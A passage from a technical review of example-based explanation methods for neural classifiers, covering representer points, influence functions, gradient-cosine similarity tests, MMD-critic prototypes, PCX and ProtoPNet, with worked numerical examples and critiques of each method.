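| Unusual cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20 | 12 |
| Dog | 0.30 | −0.30 | 40 | −12 |

The typical cat is the most similar to the query but has the smallest value, because the network has almost no error left on it. A person who asks for the strongest examples of "cat" will therefore see the unusual cat. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this as a general tendency of gradient-based methods, which mostly pick the training instances with the largest losses.

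Many networks do not meet the condition on the final layer. Yeh and colleagues adapt a trained network by keeping all the earlier layers and retraining the final one with the penalty, using the original network's outputs as the target. On CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the outputs reconstructed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the actual outputs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method could count as building an interpretable model because it requires a special final layer, although the retraining step allows it to be used on a network that is already trained.

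A plain neighbour search does not provide inhibitory examples. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on photographs of animals and found that it misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory for "antelope". Antelopes were visible in images labelled as zebra or elephant, so the network had learned to lower the antelope score for pictures that contained small antelopes beside larger animals. Yeh and colleagues suggest cleaning up these images or allowing several labels per image. They did not report retraining without the four images to test whether those images caused the mistakes. The images may explain the low antelope score, but they do not explain the high deer score.

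### The same examples for every query

Twelve different photographs had the same four images near the top of their lists, which is suspicious. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) argue that representer points explain a class and not a particular decision. When they took four CIFAR-10 test images that a network had put in the same class, the method returned the same three training images for each, in the same order.

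This can happen because the vector αᵢfᵢ is the same for every query, and a few badly fitted training images have a far larger αᵢ than the rest. The query affects the ranking only through its activation vector, and queries from one class have similar activation vectors at the last hidden layer. In a test with horses and cars, Sui and colleagues found that an image's rank followed the part of the formula that does not involve the query.

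They also object that the explanation depends on λ, which has no correct value. They found that varying λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 changed the top three training images for a single test image. This is compatible with the near-perfect correlation Yeh and colleagues reported, because many different sets of numbers add up to the same score. Matching the network's outputs therefore does not show that the score is divided correctly among the training images. It is also unclear whether the explanation is about the original network or the retrained one.

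Sui and colleagues' alternative needs no penalty. It moves the final layer's trained weights a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then writes the trained weights as the result of a step back, with each training image supplying part of that step. The calculation also corrects for how the weights depend on one another, which reduces the dominance of images with large errors. The same four test images now had different top-three lists, which suggests that the explanations have become individual. Sui and colleagues tested stability on only one of the four images, and its list stayed the same when they varied the size of the step. These results do not show that the explanations are correct.

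### Influence functions and gradients

*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) shows that representer points and influence functions are special cases of a general form that combines a training instance's importance with a measure of its similarity to the query.

An influence function estimates how much the loss on the query would rise if the network had been trained without a particular image. Retraining once for every training image would be far too slow, so the method uses gradients. The gradient of an image's loss with respect to the network's weights is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Write g(q) for the query's gradient and g(x) for a training image's. A query has no label, so a program that explains a prediction uses the predicted class in its place. These are the main measures:

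- Gradient dot product: g(q) · g(x). This estimates how much a small training step on x would reduce the loss on the query.
- Gradient cosine: the cosine of the angle between g(q) and g(x), which ignores their lengths.
- Influence function: g(q) · H⁻¹g(x), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It adjusts for the fact that changing some weights affects the loss much more than changing others.
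- Relative influence: the cosine version of the influence function.
- Fisher kernel: g(q) · I⁻¹g(x), which replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, another measure of how sensitive the network is to its weights.

Each of these can rank the training images against a query, just as Euclidean distance can. They compare two images by the changes to the network that would improve its prediction for each one. Sui and colleagues show that if the calculation includes only the final layer's weights, an influence function also contains the dot product of the two images' activation vectors, multiplied by factors that depend on the network's error on each image.

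The Hessian makes influence functions slow to compute. One of the networks that Hanawa and colleagues tested has 2.2 million weights, so its Hessian would have almost five trillion entries. They left influence functions out for that network because the calculation took too long, even with an approximation that avoids storing the whole matrix.

### Checking influence estimates by retraining

Researchers can check an influence estimate by removing the image, retraining the network and measuring the loss on the query. They disagree about how well the estimates match the results for deep networks. The formula is exact only for very small changes around a minimum of the training loss, and training a deep network often stops elsewhere. Two training runs on the same data can also end with different weights, because they start from different random values and process the images in a different order.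 The effect of removing one image out of 50,000 may be smaller than the difference between two such runs. A mismatch can therefore mean either that the estimate is bad or that a single retrained network is too noisy to test it against.

Recent work removes larger sets of training images. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the linear datamodeling score, which tests influence estimates on many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, adding up the influence estimates of its images gives a predicted effect on the query, and training a network on the subset gives the actual output. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values, averaged over many queries.

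For example, suppose the estimates for four training images are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Adding the estimates in each subset gives predicted values of 3 for the first and second images, 2 for the first and third, 1 for the second and third, and −1 for the third and fourth. If the retrained networks' scores for the query's class are 2.9, 3.1, 1.5 and 0.8, the predictions put the top two subsets in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.8. This rank-correlation score assumes that the images' effects add up. If two training images are near-duplicates, removing either one may change nothing while removing both changes a great deal, and individual estimates cannot represent that.

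This has become a common standard for new methods. *Integrated Influence* (2025) uses it, with 5,000 random subsets, to compare its method with influence functions and the newer TracIn and TRAK. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian and accounts for the randomness of training. It predicts a good match with retraining, based on the hypothesis that repeated training runs approximate Bayesian inference, meaning that they reach each setting of the weights about as often as the data makes that setting probable. If this hypothesis is false for a given network, the match may be poor.

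A high score in this test would show that a method's estimates predict what happens when many images are missing, but it would not make the method suitable for finding similar examples. The image with the largest effect on a prediction may look nothing like the query, which would baffle a person expecting a similar case.

### Three tests of fourteen measures

Hanawa and colleagues compared how well these measures pick similar examples. They used six datasets: MNIST and CIFAR-10 for images, TREC (questions sorted by the kind of answer they need) and AGNews (news articles) for text, and Vehicle and Segment for tables of numbers. On each dataset they trained at least one neural network and a logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers. They repeated every test ten times with 500 test inputs.

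The model randomization test is the first section's comparison between the rankings from a trained network and a random one. The rank correlation should be near zero, which Hanawa and colleagues regard as a minimum requirement for faithfulness. The other two tests are minimum requirements for plausibility:

- Identical class test: the most similar training instance must have the label that the network predicted for the query. An explanation such as "this is a cat because that dog is similar" would fail.
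- Identical subclass test: Hanawa and colleagues randomly merge the original classes into two new ones and train the network to tell only these two apart. The most similar instance must come from the query's original class. If cats and frogs both count as "A", a cat should still get a cat. This test uses only queries that the network classified correctly.

The last two columns give the average share of queries that passed:

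| Similarity measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
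| Dot product, raw input | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | **0.996** | **0.753** |

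Hanawa and colleagues conclude that gradient cosine is the only measure that does well in all three tests, and they recommend it.

The measures marked "passed" in the first column had quite different results. All five gradient measures had correlations within 0.08 of zero on every dataset. Euclidean distance and cosine at the last hidden layer had correlations below 0.25 on most datasets, but 0.62 and 0.60 on Segment, where a random network would have given much the same ranking as the trained one. The measures that use all hidden layers failed because of high correlations on some datasets. Cosine over all hidden layers had correlations of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment, but no more than 0.09 on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Whether a measure is model-specific therefore depends on the network and the data, so the test is worth repeating for each new classifier.

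### Why long vectors win under dot products

The measures with the worst results in the identical class test are all dot products of some kind, including the influence function and the Fisher kernel. Hanawa and colleagues explain this with an inequality. Let x be a suitable neighbour for the query q, and z an unsuitable one. The dot product ranks z above x whenever

‖x‖ < ‖z‖ cos(q, z)

This is because q · x equals ‖q‖‖x‖ cos(q, x), and a cosine is never more than 1, so q · x is at most ‖q‖‖x‖, which is less than ‖q‖‖z‖ cos(q, z). In the example with two neurons, C has a length of 6.08 and a cosine of 0.59 with the query, which multiply to about 3.58. Any training point shorter than that has a smaller dot product with the query than C does, whatever its direction.

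Gradient measures use gradients as the vectors, and training instances with large errors tend to have long gradients. On CIFAR-10, a few training images had much longer vectors than the others, and the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected only those images for queries of every class. The unusual cat with the large representer value is selected for a similar reason.

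Scaling the vectors to length 1 sometimes solves the problem. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, it raised the Fisher kernel's success rate in the identical class test from 0.20 to 0.93, but the influence function's only from 0.10 to 0.12. Picking at random among the ten classes would score about 0.10, so the influence function did little better than chance even after scaling, and long vectors can't be the whole explanation for its failure there.

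### Why gradient cosine finds the right class

The loss gradient contains the label. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine separates into two factors:

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the inputs of the query and the training instance, and r and r′ are their residuals. A residual is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's entry, so that entry is negative or zero and all others are positive or zero. cos(r, r′) can be negative only when the labels differ, because residuals for the same label have matching signs in every entry.

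Suppose a network gives a query the probabilities 0.8 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". With the predicted class as its label, the query's residual is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). One training image is a cat with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Another is a dog with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and its residual is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). The query's residual has a cosine of 0.96 with the cat's and −0.72 with the dog's. Suppose also that the dog's features are much more similar to the query's, with a cosine of 0.9 against 0.5 for the cat. Multiplying the feature and residual cosines gives −0.65 for the dog and 0.48 for the cat, so the search returns the cat.

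With two classes, the first factor is always 1 for the same label and −1 for different labels. If the features can't be negative, as in the hidden layers of many networks, no instance with a different label can score above zero. Hanawa and colleagues show that the residuals matter in the same way for a deep network on CIFAR-10.

The method's score of 0.996 in the identical class test is therefore mostly a result of how it was constructed, as is COLE's agreement. Cosine similarity at the last hidden layer scored 0.888 without using any labels, so the comparison is uneven. When the network makes a mistake, a measure that strongly favours the predicted class may also hide a training image from the correct class that is closer in activation space. Seeing that image might have alerted the user to the mistake.

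The identical subclass test is more informative, because neither the labels nor the residuals contain the original classes. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that the residual factor alone did no better than chance in it. On the seven neural networks, cosine over all hidden layers has the highest average, 0.738, and gradient cosine is second with about 0.72. Gradient cosine still has the highest average overall, 0.753, but that figure includes six logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and so are missing from the hidden-layer average.

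The order also varies with the data:

| Network | Gradient cosine | Cosine, all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | **0.98** |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.54 | **0.71** |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.43 | **0.50** |
| TREC | **0.81** | 0.77 |
| AGNews | **0.65** | 0.59 |
| Vehicle | **0.82** | 0.67 |
| Segment | 0.81 | **0.94** |

Gradient cosine was better on both text datasets and on Vehicle. Cosine over all hidden layers was better for the two CIFAR-10 networks, and its rankings also depended on the model for those networks. Someone who wants to explain a photograph classifier therefore has reason to try it, even though it failed the model randomization test overall.

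The results are much weaker when people look at more than one neighbour, as they usually do. Hanawa and colleagues counted how often all ten of the most similar instances came from the query's original class. With gradient cosine, this happened for 6 per cent of queries on the larger CIFAR-10 network and 1 per cent on the smaller one. With cosine over all hidden layers, the figures were 16 and 2 per cent. The ten neighbours retrieved for a cat will therefore usually include things other than cats that share its label.

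## Choosing representative instances of a class

ImageNet has more than a thousand training photographs per class on average, and few people will look through a whole class to find out what a network has learned from it. A few well-chosen photographs, called prototypes, can represent the rest. A program can pick them after training by comparing the activation vectors that an ordinary network produces for the photographs. A designer can also build prototypes into a network, so that it classifies every image by comparing it with them.

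### Cluster centres that are real images

Averaging the activation vectors of all the flamingo photographs gives the centre of the class, but there may be no photograph at that point to use as an example. The k-medoids method instead looks for k real instances, called medoids, that minimize the total distance from every instance to its nearest medoid. A common procedure starts with k arbitrary instances as medoids and assigns every other instance to its nearest medoid. Within each group, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest becomes the new medoid. The procedure repeats these steps until the medoids stop changing.

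For example, suppose six images have activations of 0, 1, 5, 20, 21 and 28 on a single neuron, and k is 2. The medoids are the images at 1 and 21. The averages of the two groups are 2 and 23, and no image has either value.

Poché and colleagues count such cluster centres as prototypes, but mainly as a way to understand how the data is distributed. When k-medoids is run on a classifier's activation vectors, the result depends on the classifier, the layer, the distance and the choice of images. Clustering the images labelled "flamingo" shows which varieties of flamingo the network represents differently. If the clustering instead uses the images that the network classifies as flamingos, it includes the network's mistakes, so one of the medoids might be a spoonbill.

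The user has to choose k, and any variety too small to get its own medoid disappears from the explanation.

### MMD-critic and the instances that prototypes miss

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. Its method, MMD-critic, first picks prototypes and then adds "criticisms", instances that the prototypes represent badly.

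The method measures the similarity of two instances with a kernel, usually k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, and the number γ sets how quickly it falls. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how differently the prototypes and the whole dataset are distributed:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

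Here x₁ to xₙ are the instances, z₁ to zₘ are the prototypes, and each sum covers all pairs. The first term is the average similarity between instances, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second term lowers the total when the prototypes are similar to many instances. The third raises it when the prototypes are similar to one another, which discourages near-duplicates.

Trying every set of prototypes would take too long, so the search is greedy. It starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the instance that gives the lowest MMD².

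Take ten photographs of cats, of which six show cats indoors, three show cats outdoors and one shows a cat in a costume. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the similarity be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The first term is then (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.46. These are the values of MMD² after adding each kind of photograph, with the choice at each step in bold:

| Step | Indoors | Outdoors | Costume |
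|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | **0.26** | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Second prototype | 0.26 | **0.06** | 0.26 |
| Third prototype | **0.02** | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The third prototype is another indoor cat, because MMD-critic is designed to reproduce the proportions in the data, and there are twice as many indoor cats as outdoor ones. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes a variant called ProtoDash, which gives each prototype a weight. One photograph of each kind, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would reproduce the proportions exactly.

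The greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the largest possible value of the first term minus MMD², but only under conditions that make the guarantee of little practical use. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, sets out these conditions. For 1,000 instances, the similarity between any two must be no more than about a billionth of an instance's similarity to itself. A kernel that narrow treats all instances as unrelated, which defeats the purpose of looking for representative ones.

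To find criticisms, MMD-critic calculates a "witness function" for each remaining instance:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

The value f is an instance's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. In the example with three prototypes, f is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 for an indoor cat, 0.3 − 0.33 = −0.03 for an outdoor cat and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the cat in the costume. The method picks the instances with values furthest from zero as criticisms, so the costume photograph comes first. When it picks several, an extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another.

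Because the sign of f does not matter, a criticism can also come from a group with too many prototypes. If the search had stopped after two prototypes, outdoor cats would have had a value of −0.2, and the first criticism would have been another outdoor cat. A user who assumed that every criticism is an exception would misunderstand this one.

### What the MMD-critic experiments measured

Kim and colleagues first tested the prototypes on handwritten digits by giving each test digit the label of its nearest prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than that of k-medoids and another selection method, and it fell especially fast with the first few prototypes. They compared the digits by their raw pixels, without a neural network.

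For photographs, they used 2,048-entry activation vectors from a network trained on ImageNet and ran the method on pairs of dog breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes.

They also ran a small pilot study with a similar task. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new image belonged to. Participants saw the groups in four different forms:

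| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | **87.5%** | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | **1.04** |
| A random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Jitkrittum points out that only three or four people took part. The standard deviations in accuracy were between 20 and 41 percentage points, so the study can't establish that criticisms improve on prototypes alone. Confirming even the larger gap between prototypes and random images would require a bigger study.

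The participants also had to recognise kinds of animal, not predict what a classifier would do. Good results on this task would show that prototypes and criticisms help people learn about a dataset, but would not be evidence about any model trained on it.

### Prototypes of a dataset and prototypes of a model

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* calls MMD-critic a "before the model" method because it analyses only the dataset. If it runs on raw pixels, its prototypes do not depend on any classifier, and neither do neighbours found by comparing pixels. The prototypes are useful for checking the data before training, but it is misleading to present them as evidence of how the classifier represents a typical flamingo.

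MMD-critic can run on any vectors, including the activation vectors of the classifier being explained. The dog prototypes therefore provide some information about the ImageNet network that supplied the vectors, but not about any other classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) combines MMD-critic with gradient cosine, the measure that Hanawa and colleagues recommend. It measures how similar counterfactual images are to the prototypes of a class.

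Even with the right network, two groups of flamingo photographs could have separate prototypes because of a difference in the sky that doesn't affect the classification. Comparing contributions, as COLE does for nearest neighbours, might also correct this for prototypes.

### PCX and prototypical ways of reaching a prediction

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that clusters images by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. PCX works on a trained network without altering it.

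For each training image of a class, PCX calculates the relevance of every neuron in a layer to the class score. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and works backwards. If neuron j in the later layer has a relevance of Rⱼ, each neuron i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to what it added to neuron j's weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times its weight, zⱼ is the total for neuron j, and the sum covers all neurons in the later layer. A small number added to the denominator prevents division by values close to zero.

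At the last hidden layer, relevances equal COLE's contributions, apart from the effect of that small number. The cat image in the toy network had contributions of 3, 0 and 0.5. PCX divides them by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 0.86, 0 and 0.14. In a convolutional layer, which measures the same pattern at many positions, PCX first adds up each pattern's relevance over all positions.

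Dreyer and colleagues treat each of these patterns as a concept and infer its meaning from the image regions where it was most relevant. They allow for other directions in activation space but use single neurons in their experiments.

The next step fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of each class. This describes the vectors as a set of overlapping clouds:

p(v) = λ₁N(v; μ₁, C₁) + λ₂N(v; μ₂, C₂) + …

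N is a normal distribution in many dimensions. Each cloud has a weight λ, a centre μ and a covariance matrix C, which contains how much each relevance varies and how the relevances vary together. The centres are the prototypes. Since a centre rarely coincides with a real image, the user sees the training image closest to it.

For a new image, PCX calculates log p for the predicted class and treats the prediction as unusual if the value is low compared with those for ordinary images of that class. Subtracting the nearest prototype from the image's relevance vector shows which concepts make it unusual. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.2 for water, and a new flamingo has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The differences are 0, −0.3 and 0.3, so red contributed less than usual and water more. If the relevance of water normally varies a lot between flamingos, the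 covariance matrix accounts for this, and the difference in water lowers log p by less.

### What PCX found in ImageNet

Dreyer and colleagues applied PCX to three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. The prototypes exposed many errors in ImageNet, which probably arose because its images came from keyword searches. Some prototypes for "tiger cat" showed tigers, some for "passenger car" (meant to be a railway carriage) showed buses, and some for "lacewing" (an insect) showed Leopard Lacewing butterflies.

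Other prototypes exposed shortcuts, where a network uses something that accompanies the object. For "carton", the most characteristic concept in the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered whole images. Some photographs in the class showed cats sitting in boxes. They were outliers when the class had only one prototype, but got their own when Dreyer and colleagues allowed more. Cat features raised the "carton" score for these images, and the network classified them as cartons with high probability.

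An unusual prediction can be correct, so a warning does not always indicate an error. The network correctly classified one ostrich photograph that had a low log p because a fence in front of the bird was highly relevant. An ordinary prediction can also depend on a watermark, so someone has to inspect the prototypes before relying on closeness to them as a sign that a prediction is sound.

The number of prototypes also changes what a user sees. With one prototype, "fireboat" appears as a boat spraying water, while several prototypes separate boats that are spraying from those that are not. Using more prototypes raised the share of images that PCX assigned correctly in the tests below, but the prototypes then varied more when Dreyer and colleagues changed the subset of training data.

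### Tests of relevances against activations

Dreyer and colleagues used groups of eight related ImageNet classes, such as eight kinds of cat or terrier, to test whether relevances give better prototypes than activations. They computed eight prototypes for each group and assigned each held-out image to the most likely one. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. They then added images from five other classes of the same family and measured how well log p separated these outliers from the rest. The outlier score is the probability that a random outlier looks more unusual than a random ordinary image, so 50 per cent is no better than chance.

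| Test and vectors | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prototype, relevances | **56.4%** | **66.5%** | **71.3%** |
| Correct prototype, average activations | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Outlier score, relevances | **70.9%** | **78.8%** | **82.8%** |
| Outlier score, average activations | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |

These results are averages over many layers, and later layers generally did better. As in the comparison between COLE and raw activations, some of the advantage is built in, because PCX calculates relevances for a particular class score.

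In another test, Dreyer and colleagues set the most relevant neurons of the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and measured the fall in the class score. For the three networks, the average fall was 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 with relevances, and 11.1, 13.1 and 5.9 with average activations. This test is better evidence that the prototypes reflect what the network computes, because it intervenes in the network, but the advantage of relevances is much smaller here.

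Using a Gaussian mixture made less difference than using relevances. With k-means, a simpler method that finds cluster centres but not covariances, PCX still assigned 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9 per cent of images to the correct prototype.

The last test used images from unrelated datasets, such as textures or street scenes given to a bird classifier. PCX used one prototype per class and the last convolutional layer. The table gives average outlier scores over the three networks and four unrelated datasets, for classifiers trained on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

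| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 92.0% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Energy, which combines all the class scores | 87.4% | **89.5%** | **99.6%** |
| Distance from typical activations | 80.8% | 64.7% | 84.3% |
| PCX, distance from the prototype | 97.1% | 80.9% | 98.8% |
| PCX, log p | **98.0%** | 87.2% | 99.1% |

PCX was the best method on the bird dataset, while the Energy method was slightly better on the other two. An advantage of PCX is that a person can find out why it missed an unfamiliar image. In one case, PCX accepted a blurry photograph of a scene as an ordinary "Windsor tie". Many training images in that class had low resolution, and a "blur" concept was highly relevant to both the prototype and the new photograph.

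Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that covariance estimates become unstable when a class has few images, and that they have no automatic way to choose the number of prototypes.

### ProtoPNet, a network with prototypes inside it

PCX summarises a network that does not itself use prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network that computes every class score by comparing the input image with prototypes. An earlier network from the same group also did this, but its prototypes represented whole images, and it needed a second network, called a decoder, to turn them into pictures. The decoder did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Each ProtoPNet prototype represents part of an image, such as a bird's head, and comes from a training photograph.

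The first stage is an ordinary convolutional network without its final classifier. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it outputs a 7 by 7 grid of activation vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 entries. These 49 patch vectors keep the layout of the photograph, so the top left vector corresponds roughly to the top left of the photograph.

The second stage stores prototype vectors of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten per class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB-200. For every prototype, the network calculates the squared Euclidean distance d² to each patch vector and converts it into a similarity:

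similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ε is a small positive number that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for d² = 0, 4.6 for d² = 0.01, 0.7 for d² = 1 and 0.1 for d² = 10. Only very close matches therefore get a high value. The network keeps the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the part is present anywhere in the photograph.

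The last stage computes each class score as a weighted sum of the similarities, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. With weights of 1, these two similarities would add 10.891 to the woodpecker score. The explanation shows each part of the photograph beside the matching prototype, with the similarity and weight.

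### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Chen and colleagues train the model in three steps, which can be repeated. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototype vectors together. It minimises the usual classification loss and the distance from each image's best-matching patch to the nearest prototype of its own class, while increasing the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. During this step, the weight between a prototype and its own class stays at 1, and its weight to every other class stays at −0.5.

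The prototype vectors can end up anywhere in activation space, so at this point they may not match any image patch. The second step, projection, replaces each one with the nearest activation vector of a patch from a training image of the same class.

Projection can change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, the proof requires a lead of more than 13.8 points over the next class, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing together add.

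The third step of training adjusts only the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero. Otherwise the network could classify a bird as one species mainly because the bird lacked the features of another, which would be harder to explain.

To show a prototype, Chen and colleagues stretch the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the training photograph. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values.

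### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet with six different convolutional networks and compared each with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. All of them used photographs from CUB-200, cropped around the bird:

| Convolutional network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **76.1%** | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | **78.0%** | 75.1% |
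| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | **82.3%** |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | **81.5%** |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | **80.5%** |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | **82.2%** |

ProtoPNet was more accurate with the two VGG networks and up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate with the others. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to that of the best classifiers of the time that used cropped images. The combined network can still list all its comparisons, but the list may include up to 6,000 prototypes.

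On uncropped bird photographs, three ProtoPNets had accuracies between 72.7 and 75.7 per cent individually and 80.8 per cent when combined. An ordinary network reached 84.1 per cent, and the best competitor, which highlights important parts of the image but has no prototypes, reached 86.5 per cent. Results for 196 car models were similar to those for cropped birds. ProtoPNet came within 3 percentage points of the ordinary classifiers on the cars, and three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4 per cent, against 92.8 per cent for the best competitor.

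The built-in prototypes reduce accuracy relatively little on these datasets, where classes differ in small details and most images show one object clearly. The class score is actually a weighted sum of the similarities in the explanation, which is not true of a nearest-neighbour search on an ordinary network. But the patch vectors still come from a deep network that is as hard to understand as before, and the explanation does not cover how it produced them.

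### Patches that are similar only to the network

A person who sees a bird's head beside a prototype of a head will assume that the network matched them because both look like heads. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this assumption holds only if the network and people agree about which patches are similar. They trained ProtoPNets on CUB-200, using three different convolutional networks, and tested whether the networks rate patches as similar when people do, and vice versa.

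In the first experiment, they took correctly classified photographs and picked a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would raise the prototype's similarity to another part of the bird and lower its similarity to the original part. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could not see the difference, and the network still classified every altered photograph correctly. But the explanation now matched a prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, with a similarity unusually high for these networks.

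This required deliberate interference, which may be rare in practice. In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used a more ordinary kind of damage. They applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. A similar difference between classes could easily arise if a hospital or a museum combined images from different sources.

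For species whose training photographs had been compressed, they compared compressed and original versions of test photographs. In their examples, the two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the original was much less similar to the strongest prototype. The network was also less accurate on originals, which suggests that it had learned to recognise these species by the traces of compression. The explanation showed only two similar-looking parts of birds, so a user would have attributed the match to the plumage rather than the compression.

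The similarities are faithful in this case, because the network uses them to calculate the class score. But the pictures can mislead people, because the reason they suggest for each similarity may be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly show individual examples, which establish that this mismatch can happen but not how common it is. They consider it more dangerous in medical images, where people are less able than with birds to notice that a match makes no sense.

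### Highlighted regions in the wrong place

The rectangle around a matching part can also mislead. Stretching a 7 by 7 grid over a photograph assumes that each patch vector describes the 32 by 32 pixel square at the same position. But convolutional layers combine neighbouring positions, so after many layers a patch vector can depend on pixels far outside its square. A rectangle around a bird's head may therefore leave out part of what produced the match, such as the branch below it. One way to check is to alter the pixels outside the rectangle and measure whether the similarity changes.

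*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys part-prototype models, the family of networks that began with ProtoPNet, and lists this misalignment among the open problems. In 2024, researchers published a benchmark for measuring it. The survey also reports that in medical applications the models struggle to capture the region that matters for the diagnosis.

### Repairs and remaining problems

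Many later networks were designed to fix one of ProtoPNet's weaknesses, some by changing the shape of the prototypes. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes Gen-ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can cover several positions of the grid, and XProtoNet, whose prototypes can vary in size and position. The paper argues that restricting prototypes to any particular shape limits what the network can represent. Its own design, DProtoNet, separates classification from producing explanatory images and returns to using a decoder.

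Another group of fixes addresses the uncertainty about why two patches match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations to the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. As Elhadri and colleagues describe it, the method changes one property of the image, such as its colour, and tests whether the prototype still matches. If the similarity stays high when a red patch turns grey, colour can't have mattered much. This takes more computation, but the result comes from the network itself, whereas a language model's description of the match might sound just as convincing without being faithful to the network.

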